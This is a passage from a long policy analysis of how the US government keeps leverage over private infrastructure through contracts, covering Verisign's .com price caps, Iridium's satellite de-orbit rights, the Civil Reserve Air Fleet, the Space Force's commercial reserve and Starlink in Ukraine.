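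NTIA (2018) said the amendment repealed "Obama-era price controls" and reduced the regulatory burden on Verisign, in line with the Trump administration's priorities. The amendment cites competition from national domains, newer generic domains and social media. This argument is reasonable for new customers, since a café opening today may need only a social media page, but it is much weaker for an established business, which would lose links, email addresses and customers if it gave up its .com name.

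NTIA received little in return. It announced a "new commitment" from Verisign to run .com without regard to the content of websites, but according to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*, a history of the arrangement, Verisign had already agreed to this in 2016. NTIA appears to have given up the freeze because it no longer wanted it, since it does not seem to have needed to make a concession to extend the agreement. Under the 2012 terms, the department could extend it for as long as ICANN extended the registry agreement, which already ran to 2024 with the freeze in place.

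ICANN could still have refused the rises. The Internet Commerce Association (2020), which represents domain owners, pointed out that under Amendment 35 ICANN "may" agree to them, and that ICANN had promised only to negotiate in good faith. ICANN accepted the full 7 per cent in March 2020. Verisign agreed to pay it $20 million over five years for work on the security and stability of the domain name system. The trade news site Domain Incite estimated that the rises would bring Verisign close to a billion dollars over the life of the contract. ICANN's regular fee from Verisign is 25 cents per name per year whatever the price, so ICANN had no direct financial reason to want higher prices and little reason to oppose them.

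### How the rises add up

Four rises of 7 per cent would take a price of $7.85 to $10.29 (7.85 × 1.07⁴). The actual price reached $10.26 because Verisign rounded down each year to stay within the cap. Four more rises from $10.26 give $13.45 with straight compounding, the figure in webhosting.today's *Verisign starts a four-year .com price cycle* (2026). Rounding down each year gives $13.42, the figure in Domain Name Wire's *Verisign raising wholesale .com prices* (2026).

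| Date of rise | Previous fee × 1.07 | New wholesale fee |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $8.3995 | $8.39 |
| September 2022 | $8.9773 | $8.97 |
| September 2023 | $9.5979 | $9.59 |
| September 2024 | $10.2613 | $10.26 |
| November 2026 | $10.9782 | $10.97 |
| Second rise of the current cycle | $11.7379 | $11.73 |
| Third rise | $12.5511 | $12.55 |
| Fourth rise, by October 2030 | $13.4285 | $13.42 |

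Verisign cannot carry an unused price rise into a later year, because each rise is limited to 7 per cent above the lower of the previous year's cap and the highest price it charged that year. It froze the fee in 2020 because of the pandemic but did not lose a rise. The contract's pricing year runs from 26 October to 25 October, so Verisign could still use the first year's allowance when it raised the fee on 1 September 2021.

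If Verisign takes every allowed increase, the fee grows by an average of 4.6 per cent a year and doubles about every 15 years. The average from 2012 to 2024 was only about 2.3 per cent a year, but that period included the freeze, and Amendment 35 has no equivalent. The amendment's six-year pattern repeats for as long as the agreement renews, and Verisign never has to show that its costs have gone up.

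### The choice in 2024

The agreement was due to renew on 30 November 2024, and NTIA had to give notice "within one hundred twenty days" before the end of the term. The phrase is badly drafted because it could mean any time in the last four months. Critics treated 2 August, the start of that period, as the deadline.

In late July the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, urged NTIA to threaten to end the cooperative agreement. Its paper *A Call for .Com-petition* estimated that Verisign would make $6.73 profit on each $10.26 fee, and that a 10 per cent margin would support a price less than half as high. The group accepted that NTIA had lost its right to put .com out to tender, but argued that ending the agreement would trigger a renegotiation between Verisign and ICANN and remove the protection from antitrust claims that the government had given their deal. On this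 view, NTIA could demand the pre-2018 terms as a condition of staying.

In a regulatory filing that Domain Incite quoted, Verisign called the campaign "wrong" and said it was based on a misunderstanding of the agreement. The company argued that removing the government would not have the effect the campaigners expected. It could also point to the clause requiring both parties to consent to any amendment.

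On the day of the deadline, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson (2024), wrote to Verisign that the agency intended to renew the agreement and welcomed the company's willingness to discuss prices. Verisign said publicly that the letters did not oblige it to change its prices. The talks failed after several months. On 29 November, NTIA said in *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) that lower prices would be in the public interest but that it had no authority to set them. It added that prices could be higher without the agreement.

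NTIA was right that it could not dictate a price. In 2012 the department had in effect set one by making the cap a condition of renewal, but it no longer had a renewal to withhold. The warning about higher prices was only partly right, because the cap would have survived in the registry agreement and Verisign would still have needed ICANN's consent to raise it. But in 2020 ICANN had accepted the largest rises available, so NTIA had reason to worry about leaving the decision to ICANN alone.

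Halving the fee on about 159 million names would have cost Verisign more than $800 million a year, so the threat would have worked only if Verisign believed that NTIA's departure put its control of the registry in serious danger. Before 2018, Verisign could plausibly have believed this. Under Amendment 35, it could expect to keep .com if NTIA left, and might even have gained some freedom on price. The antitrust risk was real but did not depend on NTIA leaving, since the department had repeatedly said that its approval was not intended to give Verisign immunity from antitrust law.

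The threat might still have won a smaller concession. A public break with the government could have unsettled investors and encouraged the Justice Department to examine the contracts. NTIA never tested this, because it promised to renew before the talks began. It could instead have given notice and spent the next four months negotiating a replacement, at the risk of losing its remaining veto if the talks failed. The failure of the actual talks is therefore weak evidence of whether the American Economic Liberties Project was right.

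Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jerrold Nadler took up the cause on 21 November, more than three months after the supposed deadline. Their letter urged NTIA to investigate prices and, if consumers would benefit, to refuse renewal at the next opportunity (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024). They also claimed that non-renewal would trigger competitive bidding. Refusing to approve a registry renewal would probably have led to bidding under the 2006 terms, but Amendment 35 removed that consequence.

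### The next price window

NTIA said in 2024 that Verisign could not raise the fee before 1 September 2026. Verisign did not raise it that September because, under the registry agreement, the new window did not open until 26 October. webhosting.today attributes the confusion over the date to Verisign's habit of raising the fee each September in the previous cycle, late in the pricing year.

This time Verisign scheduled an increase for six days after the window opened. On 23 April Verisign (2026) announced that the fee would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November. It had to give six months' notice but did not need NTIA's approval. Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026), published later that month, gives $10.97 as the fee in force, although the increase had not yet taken effect.

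The extra 71 cents is worth about $114 million a year on the 161.0 million .com names counted in Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 386.9 Million Domain Name Registrations*. Verisign will receive the money gradually, because owners could renew for up to ten years at the old price before November. Its operating margin was already 68 per cent in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire.

Verisign's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, complained that registrars can charge whatever they like while Verisign cannot (Murphy, 2026, *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*). Verisign is right about the resale market, where a speculator's asking price may have little to do with the wholesale fee. But someone renewing a name can choose among competing registrars, and would probably benefit from at least part of a cut in the wholesale fee.

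If Verisign makes all its remaining permitted increases each November, the fee will reach $13.42 in November 2029. NTIA's next deadline for ending the agreement is 2 August 2030, if critics in 2024 read the notice clause correctly.

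## Iridium: a right to bring down satellites on a change of owner

Under a contract from December 2000, the US government could order Iridium, which runs a satellite telephone network, to take its satellites out of orbit if the company went bankrupt, changed hands or let its insurance lapse. The government never gave that order. It lost the right when Iridium replaced its first generation of satellites between 2017 and 2019, because the contract didn't cover the new ones.

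### The rescue

The electronics company Motorola designed the network and launched most of its satellites in 1997 and 1998. The project cost about $5 billion. The 66 working satellites relay calls to one another, so the phones work on the open ocean and at the poles. The original owner, Iridium LLC, opened for business in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Its phones were bulky and expensive, and ordinary mobile networks had spread faster than its planners expected.

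The Pentagon wanted the network to survive. The Pentagon had its own ground station in Hawaii, which worked only with Iridium's satellites and let military calls bypass the commercial ground station.

Investors led by Dan Colussy, a former president of the airline Pan Am, formed Iridium Satellite and bought the assets for $25 million, about half a per cent of what the network had cost. The Pentagon gave the new company a two-year airtime contract worth $72 million, nearly three times the purchase price, with options that could raise the total to $252 million by 2007.

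Even with this money, Motorola still feared lawsuits. A falling satellite can damage property or kill someone, and the victims might sue Motorola as the manufacturer even if it no longer owned the satellite. Motorola had insurance for bringing the fleet down immediately, but that cover would end if Iridium Satellite took over. Motorola therefore intended to de-orbit the satellites (lower them until they fall into the atmosphere) unless the government agreed to protect the company.

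### What each side promised

Iridium Satellite, Boeing, Motorola and the government made that bargain in the *Indemnification Contract* of 5 December 2000. Boeing was a party because it was going to operate the satellites.

The first two clauses deal with insurance. Iridium Satellite had to carry the maximum liability insurance available on the market until every satellite had come to rest on the ground. If it stopped paying the premiums, Boeing had to pay them.

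Clause 3 contains the government's right to order Iridium Satellite, Boeing or both to de-orbit the satellites. The government could do this "in its sole discretion" and at no cost to itself after any of these events:

- Iridium Satellite failed to pay its premiums or maintain its insurance.
- It went bankrupt.
- Someone bought the company or any major asset in the system.
- It replaced Boeing as the operator.
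- It failed to give a notice that the contract required.
- Eight and a half years had passed since the contract took effect.

The government could also order down any single working satellite that had spent more than seven years in orbit.

Clause 4 required Iridium Satellite to give at least 60 days' notice before a sale. Together with the right to de-orbit, this notice gave the government something close to a veto over buyers. The government could not stop a sale, but anyone who bought the company without its assurance risked losing the satellites immediately afterwards.

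In clauses 5 to 7 the government agreed to indemnify Motorola, meaning it would pay claims and losses that Motorola would otherwise bear. The indemnity covered death, injury and property damage from contact with the satellites, whatever the cause. It applied only to amounts that insurance, Boeing or others did not pay. By 2009 Iridium's policy covered $500 million per accident and Motorola had a separate $1 billion policy, so the government would probably have paid only after an exceptionally large accident or if an insurer refused a claim.

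Boeing controlled the satellites and had also signed the government's contract, so the government did not have to depend on a court to make a reluctant owner obey. The 2010 version of Boeing's operating agreement with Iridium, the *Amended and Restated Contract*, let Boeing begin de-orbiting on its own authority if an event in the government's contract required it. Iridium could not challenge this through the agreement's dispute procedure and would owe Boeing about $16.4 million for the work. A change of operator was one of the triggers because a new operator would not have made Boeing's promise to the government.

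The right was of little use in ordinary disputes. The government's own forces used the network, so a threat to destroy it over a late notice from Iridium would not have been credible. The threat was more believable if the owner was bankrupt and uninsured and its satellites were running out of fuel, because the government might then lose less by giving up the service than by leaving the satellites in orbit. Iridium's annual reports describe the right as a way to control liability, and the right's terms fit that purpose better than a general wish to direct the company.

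### The statute behind the bargain

The *Tingey* rule does not cover contracts that a law forbids, and the Antideficiency Act was an obstacle to an open-ended promise to Motorola. The Act generally prohibits officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, and nobody could know in advance how much a falling satellite might cost.

Public Law 85-804 provided a way around this. The 1958 act lets the president authorise agencies with national defence functions to make or change contracts without regard to other contracting laws, if the president considers that this would "facilitate the national defense". An executive order delegates this power to agencies, and since 1971 it has allowed them to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks even if the cost exceeds appropriated funds.

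The Iridium contract follows this scheme closely. Its preamble records the government's finding that the contract would facilitate the national defence, and clause 6 classifies any contact with the listed satellites as an unusually hazardous risk.

The government therefore needed a statute to promise the indemnity, but it obtained the right to de-orbit the satellites by contract. Public Law 85-804 gave the Pentagon no power to command a satellite company. Iridium Satellite and Boeing accepted the de-orbit condition because Motorola would not release the satellites without the indemnity. Congress had approved this kind of bargain in general terms 42 years earlier, and it did not have to vote on whether the Pentagon should be able to shut down a private telephone network.

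A government can get this kind of control by contract only if it has something unusual to offer. A company that can buy enough insurance on the market has no reason to accept such a condition in return for an indemnity.

### The dates on which the rights matured

The contract took effect when the government's contracting officer signed it on 5 December 2000. From 5 June 2009, the government was entitled to order the whole satellite fleet brought down, even without any fault or change of owner.

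The seven-year rule for individual satellites began to apply earlier. Motorola launched the first ones in May 1997, so the government could order them down from May 2004. The last two spares went up in June 2002 and reached seven years in June 2009.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2000 | Contract takes effect |
| May 2004 | First satellites reach seven years in orbit |
| 5 June 2009 | Government may order down the whole fleet |
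| June 2009 | Last spares reach seven years in orbit |
| 29 September 2009 | Iridium's owners sell the company |
| 7 September 2010 | Government postpones its right over the whole fleet |
| 1 January 2015 | Government may withdraw the postponement without giving a reason |

The parties presumably chose these periods because they expected the satellites to wear out. Iridium's engineers kept them working much longer, partly by changing the software on board. By 2009 the company expected the satellites to provide good service until about 2014, so the deadline arrived while the network was still useful and profitable.

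### The sale in 2009

The buyer was GHL Acquisition Corp., a listed shell company known as GHQ that had raised money to buy a business. It acquired Iridium Satellite's parent company on 29 September 2009 and renamed itself Iridium Communications.

This may not have counted as a "sale or transfer" of Iridium Satellite, because the subsidiary still belonged to the same parent and the contract does not define the phrase. The government had a good argument that it did count, since under a narrow reading an owner could avoid the trigger by selling the parent instead. But the government did not need that argument, because the eight-and-a-half-year period had ended almost four months earlier and it could already order the fleet brought down regardless of who owned it.

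Motorola had separate contract terms that might entitle it to money on a change of control. In August 2009 GHQ told its shareholders that it was unclear how these terms applied to the deal. Motorola wanted about $3.9 million in cash and 1.5 million GHQ shares, then worth about $14.7 million, in exchange for deleting the terms. It also wanted early payment of $12.3 million that Iridium owed it.

Iridium's filings mention neither such a demand from the government nor a waiver of the sale trigger. Its annual report for 2009, *Form 10-K* (2010), still listed a sale among the events that would allow the government to de-orbit the fleet, and reported that the company was discussing an extension of the June 2009 deadline.

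Those talks produced Iridium's *De-Orbit Postponement Modification for Contract DCA100-01-C-3001*, which all four parties signed in September 2010. For the previous 15 months, the government had held an immediate right to order the fleet out of orbit. It agreed to postpone that right, but could withdraw its agreement on or after 1 January 2015, or earlier if certain things went wrong.

The new conditions mostly concerned safety. Iridium had to supply tracking data so that the government could predict collisions. One of its satellites had hit a dead Russian satellite in February 2009, which probably made this requirement more urgent. The government could also withdraw the postponement if more than four satellites lacked the fuel for a 12-month de-orbit, if an insurer cancelled a required policy, or if Iridium failed to correct a breach of its debris plan.

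The government could also order the satellites down if Iridium's airtime contracts with the Pentagon ended. The US government accounted for $78.7 million of Iridium's revenue in 2010, or 23 per cent, but without the satellites the company would also lose the other 77 per cent. The condition makes sense if the government was willing to bear the risk of the satellites only while it was using them.

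The modification postponed only the right that depended on the passage of time. Iridium's *Form 10-K* for 2010 again listed a sale as a separate trigger, so a later buyer would still have needed to consider that right. It is doubtful that the government could have used the 2009 sale as a reason to act years later. The modification preserved the government's rights if it did not act on one of the new conditions, but a sale was not one of those conditions. A court might also have been unsympathetic to a government that had negotiated with the new owners and then objected to their purchase.

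### The replacement fleet

Iridium launched its second-generation satellites, Iridium NEXT, between January 2017 and January 2019. The old satellites had stayed in service past the 2015 date, and the company retired them as the new ones took over.

The government's right almost certainly did not extend to the new fleet. The contract defined the system as the one "originally deployed by Motorola" and identified its satellites by a list in Annex A. The list included some satellites that Motorola had not yet launched, but the indemnity applied to those only if they were launched before 1 January 2003 and reached orbit. The 2010 modification used the same list. Boeing's 2010 operating agreement expressly excluded Iridium NEXT from its definition of the old system, although that agreement could not by itself limit the government's rights.

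The best counter-argument is that the seven-year rule refers to "any individual functioning satellite" and does not mention the annex, so read alone it could include a satellite launched in 2017. But an owner who wanted to keep an older satellite in orbit had to show that it could still function within the original system, which would make little sense for a satellite in a different network.

The contract's purpose also counts against the broader reading. The government obtained the right because it had agreed to pay claims against Motorola. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, designed the new satellites, so the government had no reason to protect Motorola against claims about them.

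The government had a chance to negotiate a similar right over Iridium NEXT in 2010. Iridium was planning to spend about $2.7 billion on the new fleet and needed the old one to earn money until the new one was ready. The government could have destroyed the old fleet at any time, so it had strong leverage. It asked for insurance, fuel reserves and tracking data for the old satellites. Officials may have seen no need for control over the new ones, or may have thought the licensing system was enough.

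The government's promise to Motorola lasts longer than its control over the satellites. The indemnity covers each listed satellite until it comes to rest on the ground, even if the contract ends. Several satellites failed in orbit, and nobody can steer them down. They may take many decades to fall, and the government carries a liability for them during that time.

### What the government can still do as a customer

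The Pentagon kept buying airtime, signing a five-year contract worth $400 million in 2013 and a seven-year contract worth $738.5 million in September 2019. The average price rose from $36 million a year under the original Iridium contract to about $105 million under the latest one, which allows an unlimited number of government users.

The 2019 contract was due to end in September 2026. On 11 September the US Space Force, which now manages it, used an option to extend it to March 2027 at the same rate (Iridium, 2026). Iridium expects to renew the contract in 2027. The extension gives the government six more months of service without committing it to a long contract while the company's ownership is uncertain.

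Rocket Lab, an American rocket and satellite manufacturer, agreed in June 2026 to buy Iridium. Iridium's shareholders approved the deal in September, and the companies expect to complete it by mid-2027. The initial deadline is 28 June 2027, with possible extensions to 28 December if regulators need longer, according to Rocket Lab's August prospectus (Rocket Lab, 2026). The current airtime contract will probably run out before the new owner takes control.

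The government still has considerable leverage over Iridium as a customer. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid Iridium $27.6 million for airtime, 15 per cent of service revenue. It also paid for nearly all of the $39.2 million in engineering and support work. Together these made up roughly 27 per cent of total revenue.

Losing the airtime contract would hurt Iridium more than the contract's share of revenue suggests. The satellites cost almost the same to run whether or not soldiers use them, and other customers would not need the capacity this freed. If costs stayed the same, Iridium would lose about a fifth of its operating earnings, as the company measures them, while carrying $2.1 billion in net debt. Rocket Lab therefore has good reason to want the renewal settled.

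Leaving Iridium would also be expensive for the government. In its 2010 filing, Iridium argued that the Pentagon would have to spend heavily to replace the service because the Pentagon's ground station and handsets worked only with Iridium's network. The company had an interest in saying so, and newer satellite networks may since have made some uses easier to replace. But military equipment with built-in Iridium terminals would still need new hardware, so a government threat to leave immediately would be hard to believe.

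The Space Force could more realistically use the renewal to obtain specific promises, such as continued service for a fixed period or a right to end the contract if Rocket Lab later sells the network. The Space Force could get those promises more easily before March than after signing another long contract, but they would be much weaker than the right of 2000. If Iridium found a buyer that the Pentagon disliked, the Pentagon could stop paying for calls but could not use the airtime contract to bring down the satellites.

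The government has a stronger check on the sale under the Communications Act, which requires the Federal Communications Commission to approve transfers of control over satellite licences. Iridium's 2009 sale went through this process, according to the FCC. Rocket Lab and Iridium applied for approval on 10 August 2026, and their antitrust waiting period ended two days later, according to MLex's *Rocket Lab, Iridium receive US antitrust approval, file with US FCC* (2026). The requirement covers any satellites Iridium is licensed to operate, so it still applies after the company replaced its fleet. But the commission makes the decision, and the Pentagon can only try to persuade it.

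## The Civil Reserve Air Fleet: airlines that commit aircraft by contract

Since 1951, US airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet have promised aircraft and crews for military emergencies in return for the chance to compete for the Pentagon's everyday transport business. They sign new contracts every few years and pledge aircraft from their current fleets, so the government has kept its claim even though the airlines have replaced their aircraft several times. By contrast, it lost its right over Iridium's satellites when the company replaced them.

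The programme grew out of the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, when American and British forces and civilian airlines supplied West Berlin during a Soviet blockade. The airlift convinced the Pentagon that it would need extra aircraft in a major war, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department set up the fleet on 15 December 1951, according to the Transportation Department's *Civil Reserve Airfleet Allocations*. GAO's *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (1978) notes that the Pentagon gets emergency airlift without having to buy the aircraft, pay the crews or maintain anything in peacetime.

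### What each side gives

An airline that wants to join the international part of the fleet must commit 40 per cent of its suitable aircraft and keep four complete crews for each one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). It also needs a year's experience of comparable commercial flying and must pass a military inspection of its aircraft, training and maintenance. The Pentagon then reviews its safety record and finances every six months.

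In return, the airline becomes eligible for peacetime charter flights carrying troops and cargo. U.S. Transportation Command's *FY25 Award* (2024) announced 30 such contracts on 1 October 2024. They run for two years, with government options to extend them to March 2031. They also cover "any period of CRAF activation", so an airline cannot avoid serving in an emergency by waiting for its contract to expire.

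The contracts have a total face value of $4.0 billion for the first two years, according to AFCEA's *US Transportation Command Awards Contract to Airline Companies*. That averages about $67 million a year per contract, but the average is misleading because members compete for individual flights. In April 2026, for example, Atlas Air beat five other members to win an order that HigherGov, a contracts database, values at up to $3.5 million.

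Membership has grown since August 2021, when 24 carriers were under contract. In March 2026 General Randall Reed (2026), the head of Transportation Command, told senators in *Statement of General Randall Reed* that there were 29, the most on record. He said the fleet would add 253 aircraft for flights between theatres of war. The Congressional Research Service gave a total of 450 aircraft for 2021, but that included short-range and domestic aircraft, so the two figures are not comparable.

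### How an activation works

The Pentagon asks for volunteers first and considers activating the fleet only if they and its own aircraft cannot meet the need, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The head of Transportation Command then gives the order, with the defence secretary's approval. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war in one theatre and Stage III for national mobilisation. Depending on the stage, an airline has 24 to 72 hours after receiving a task to get aircraft and crews ready.

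The airlines keep operating their own aircraft under civil aviation rules and have the right to refuse a flight because of its operational risk. This may be a serious limit in a war against an enemy with long-range missiles, because the most dangerous flights could be among those the military most needs. Reed warned in his statement that such weapons increasingly threaten transport aircraft and bases.

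An airline that refuses without such a reason risks losing its peacetime business. Under *Part 5552*, a set of clauses for military transport contracts, the government may suspend or temporarily stop using a carrier that fails to meet its obligations. The government could also decline to extend the airline's contract at the next option date.

### Three activations in 75 years

The Pentagon first activated the fleet on 17 August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It started with Stage I, moved up to Stage II in January 1991 and ended the activation that May. The second activation supported the invasion of Iraq and lasted from February to June 2003.

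The third activation began on 22 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. The Pentagon called up 18 aircraft under Stage I: four from United, three each from American, Atlas, Delta and Omni, and two from Hawaiian. They picked up evacuees at bases and temporary havens elsewhere rather than flying into Kabul, which freed military aircraft for the flights in and out of the city.

The 2021 activation gave the Pentagon the extra aircraft quickly, but it was an easy test. It took only 4 per cent of the fleet and did not send the airlines to the most dangerous airport. The Pentagon did not expect it to have a major effect on commercial flights. The government has never ordered Stage III, so nobody knows how the airlines would respond if they had to stop serving many of their customers for months.

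The government has also met emergencies without calling up the fleet. Early in the Covid pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency hired private aircraft to bring protective equipment from overseas. Because the government rarely calls up the fleet, the commitment costs airlines little, which helps to keep them in the programme.

### Why the airlines keep their promises

Under the leverage test, an airline will keep its promise if an activation would cost it less than losing its military business. The expected cost is small because the three activations together lasted well under two years and the government paid for the flights. An airline can earn military revenue every year.

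The government's threat to suspend a cargo carrier is also believable because others could bid for the work. NTIA had no alternative to ICANN in 2012. The Pentagon would be in a similar position only if many airlines refused at once.

Regular renewal lets each side adjust the agreement before it fails. An airline that finds the commitment too expensive can leave when its contract ends, and the government can change the terms before the next round. Continued signing is therefore better evidence that airlines are willing to take part than a promise made in 1951 would be.

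The incentive is much weaker for some airlines than for others. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Congressional Budget Office found that military charters provided about 5 per cent of the air transport industry's cargo revenue and 2 per cent of its passenger revenue, even during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Three small cargo companies received about 80 per cent of that charter business in 2006. A suspension could be very damaging for one of those companies, but a large passenger airline might hardly notice it.

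A large airline may still join because the expected cost is also small. That cost could rise in a long war, because if the Pentagon took a large part of the airline's fleet, passengers might move to competitors and not come back. The shared 40 per cent rule reduces this risk, since the airline's main American competitors would probably have to give up aircraft too, but it doesn't stop passengers from moving to foreign airlines.

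### How much depends on statutes

The fleet operates under Title I of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. If an airline refused an activation, the president could in principle order it to fly. But most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and its lapses are a rough test of how much the airlines' cooperation depends on the law.

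The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The earlier lapse began about two months into the Gulf activation and outlasted it. While the Act was out of force, the airlines kept flying and the Pentagon moved up to Stage II. The later lapse came when there was no activation. It does not seem to have driven airlines away, since Reed described the programme as "fully subscribed" four months later.

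This is good evidence that the contracts can work without a power to compel the airlines, but weaker evidence that they could work without any statute. The airlines had joined while the Act was in force, and Congress could have revived it quickly if they had refused to fly. A separate federal law also generally reserves the Pentagon's airlift contracts for airlines that have committed aircraft to the fleet. Without that law, an airline could stay out, avoid the cost of the commitment and underbid the members for peacetime work. That law may therefore matter more from day to day than the power to compel.

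Congress may soon narrow the president's power to compel under the Defense Production Act. Congress had extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and in late October the administration announced a new use of it to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years. But the bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Some of the minor regional crises that Stage I covers might not qualify, and the Pentagon would then have to rely on the contracts alone.

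### Weak points

The airlines' reward depends on how much the military needs to move in peacetime. In 2007 the Pentagon worried that airlines would have less reason to join once the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down, and it asked to guarantee them more business at the start of each year. The Congressional Budget Office (2007) examined the proposal and doubted that a fall in military work would greatly harm the industry. It thought even the three small cargo companies could cope. But an airline that can easily do without military work has less reason to keep aircraft in the fleet.

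The incentive also depends on how the Pentagon distributes the work. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003) found that Boeing 747s flew 94 per cent of the 946 commercial missions in the first ten months of the 2002 financial year. More than 40 per cent of recent missions did not fill the aircraft. Smaller wide-body aircraft could have carried some of these loads, perhaps more cheaply, and given work to more members. The Air Force did not collect the information it needed to choose the best aircraft type for each flight. GAO judged that the fleet could respond as planned but that its incentives might need an overhaul.

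A decade later, GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013) still urged the Pentagon to manage the airlines' share of the work. This is difficult partly because military crews need flying hours for training, and airlines are not paid for the cargo carried on those flights.

More recent warnings concern the supply of aircraft. The programme's manager, David Atkinson, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a couple of carriers were struggling with the cost and availability of replacement aircraft, but expected none to leave. Reed also mentioned manufacturing delays. In November 2026 the Air Force's mobility chief warned that manufacturers were building too few wide-body aircraft to meet demand, which could make the fleet less reliable, according to Aviation Week's *Widebody Underproduction May Hamper Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Better contract terms would not solve this problem, since airlines can only commit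 aircraft they have.

### A similar reserve for satellites

The US Space Force is trying to copy the model with its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve. The Air Force secretary approved the plan in 2023, and it has three levels, according to Air Force Times' *Space Force finalizes plan for commercial surge capacity during crisis* (2023). At the lowest level, companies provide a minimum service in peacetime. They provide more in a regional conflict or major crisis, and in a full war they must serve the government ahead of their other customers.

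Elon Musk's refusal to activate Starlink in some regions during the war in Ukraine made officials more anxious about such promises. The Space Force's chief, General Chance Saltzman, said that detailed contracts would protect the military if an executive changed their mind. A year later, the Space Force was still drafting terms for companies that deny service in a conflict, according to Defense News' *Space Force plans to award 20 contracts for commercial reserve by 2026* (2024).

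The Space Force's commercial reserve has grown slowly. In 2024 the service hoped to award five contracts in 2025 and about 15 in 2026. In March 2025 it awarded four pilot contracts worth $1.1 million in total, all for tracking objects in space (Defense News, *Space Force commercial office eyes pilot for quick-reaction launches*, 2025). It later requested $7.5 million for contracts with up to ten companies in 2026 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space Force's Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*).

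The first six operational contracts followed on 22 October 2026. They also cover space tracking, and the companies include Anduril, LeoLabs and Slingshot Aerospace. The companies promise to supply agreed services when military demand rises, according to Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Makes CASR Awards for Space Domain Awareness*. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force names first six CASR space tracking firms* puts the contracts' total value at $1.37 million. That averages about $228,000 each, which may be enough to secure extra data from companies that already work with the military, but is far too little to persuade a company to build spare capacity or abandon its best customers in a war. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies made a similar point, saying that "companies do not build extra capacity for sport".

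The government has not decided whether it could make a satellite company cut off other customers during a conflict, or whether it would compensate the company for satellites that an enemy damaged. Compensation is a bigger problem for satellite operators than for airlines, because an airline can keep its aircraft at home rather than fly a dangerous mission, but an operator cannot bring its satellites home when a war starts.

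The Space Force is considering adding satellite communications to the reserve later. A rule that gives the government priority would be especially expensive for satellite communications companies, because a war could increase both military and commercial demand for the same capacity.

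## Starlink: a government that depends on its supplier

The Pentagon can suspend an airline that breaks its promise because other airlines want the work, but it has no such choice in satellite internet. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, runs Starlink, which provides internet access through small terminals on the ground, at sea or in the air. Starlink has roughly 10,000 satellites, more than 60 per cent of all those in orbit, and no rival offers a comparable service, according to Jeans's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, a Reuters report from May 2026. The Pentagon had no contract for Starlink in Ukraine when Musk refused a request for coverage near Crimea in September 2022, but it has since spent billions of dollars on SpaceX's satellite services. Although its contracts gave it a right to service, it had little power to resist when SpaceX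 asked for more money during the Iran war.

### The Crimea request of 2022

SpaceX sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Copp (2023) reported in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that SpaceX was supplying them free, without a military contract, when Ukraine asked in September 2022 for coverage to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol in Crimea. Musk refused because he feared that Russia would respond with a nuclear attack. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023).

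The refusal became widely known a year later through an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which got an important detail wrong. In the excerpt, Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" near the Crimean coast, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. Isaacson withdrew this claim, and The Washington Post, which had published the excerpt, issued a correction. According to the correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk had disabled coverage within 100 km of the coast before the attack began, and he refused to activate it when the Ukrainians found out and asked. Musk, however, wrote that the areas had never been active, so SpaceX had not deactivated anything.

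In all the later accounts, Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk said no. They differ only on whether SpaceX had switched the area off earlier or had never switched it on. The correction does not affect a separate Reuters report that Musk's 2022 order to turn Starlink off in parts of Ukraine disrupted a Ukrainian counteroffensive. LB.ua's *АР* (2026), which relays an Associated Press story, places those shut-offs in the Kherson and Donetsk regions.

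Without a contract, the Pentagon had no promise from SpaceX to enforce and no payments for the service to withhold. It had some influence because it bought rocket launches from the company, but using that influence would have put those launches at risk. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in September 2023 that the military needed assurances that commercial services would be available. Without them, he thought, such services were convenient in peacetime, but the military could not rely on them in war.

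### What the contracts changed

By then the Pentagon was paying for Starlink in Ukraine, so SpaceX owed it a service. Copp reported that the Pentagon would not disclose the contract's terms or cost, citing operational security. The Pentagon also started buying Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. *U.S. Space Force Hedges Its Bets on SpaceX Starlink* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the Space Force's 2023 Starshield contract was worth $70 million.

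The Starshield contract dates from 1 September 2023, according to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026). It is a framework under which a Space Force office places individual orders as needed. Officials can therefore buy more service without asking Congress for new authority, provided they have the money.

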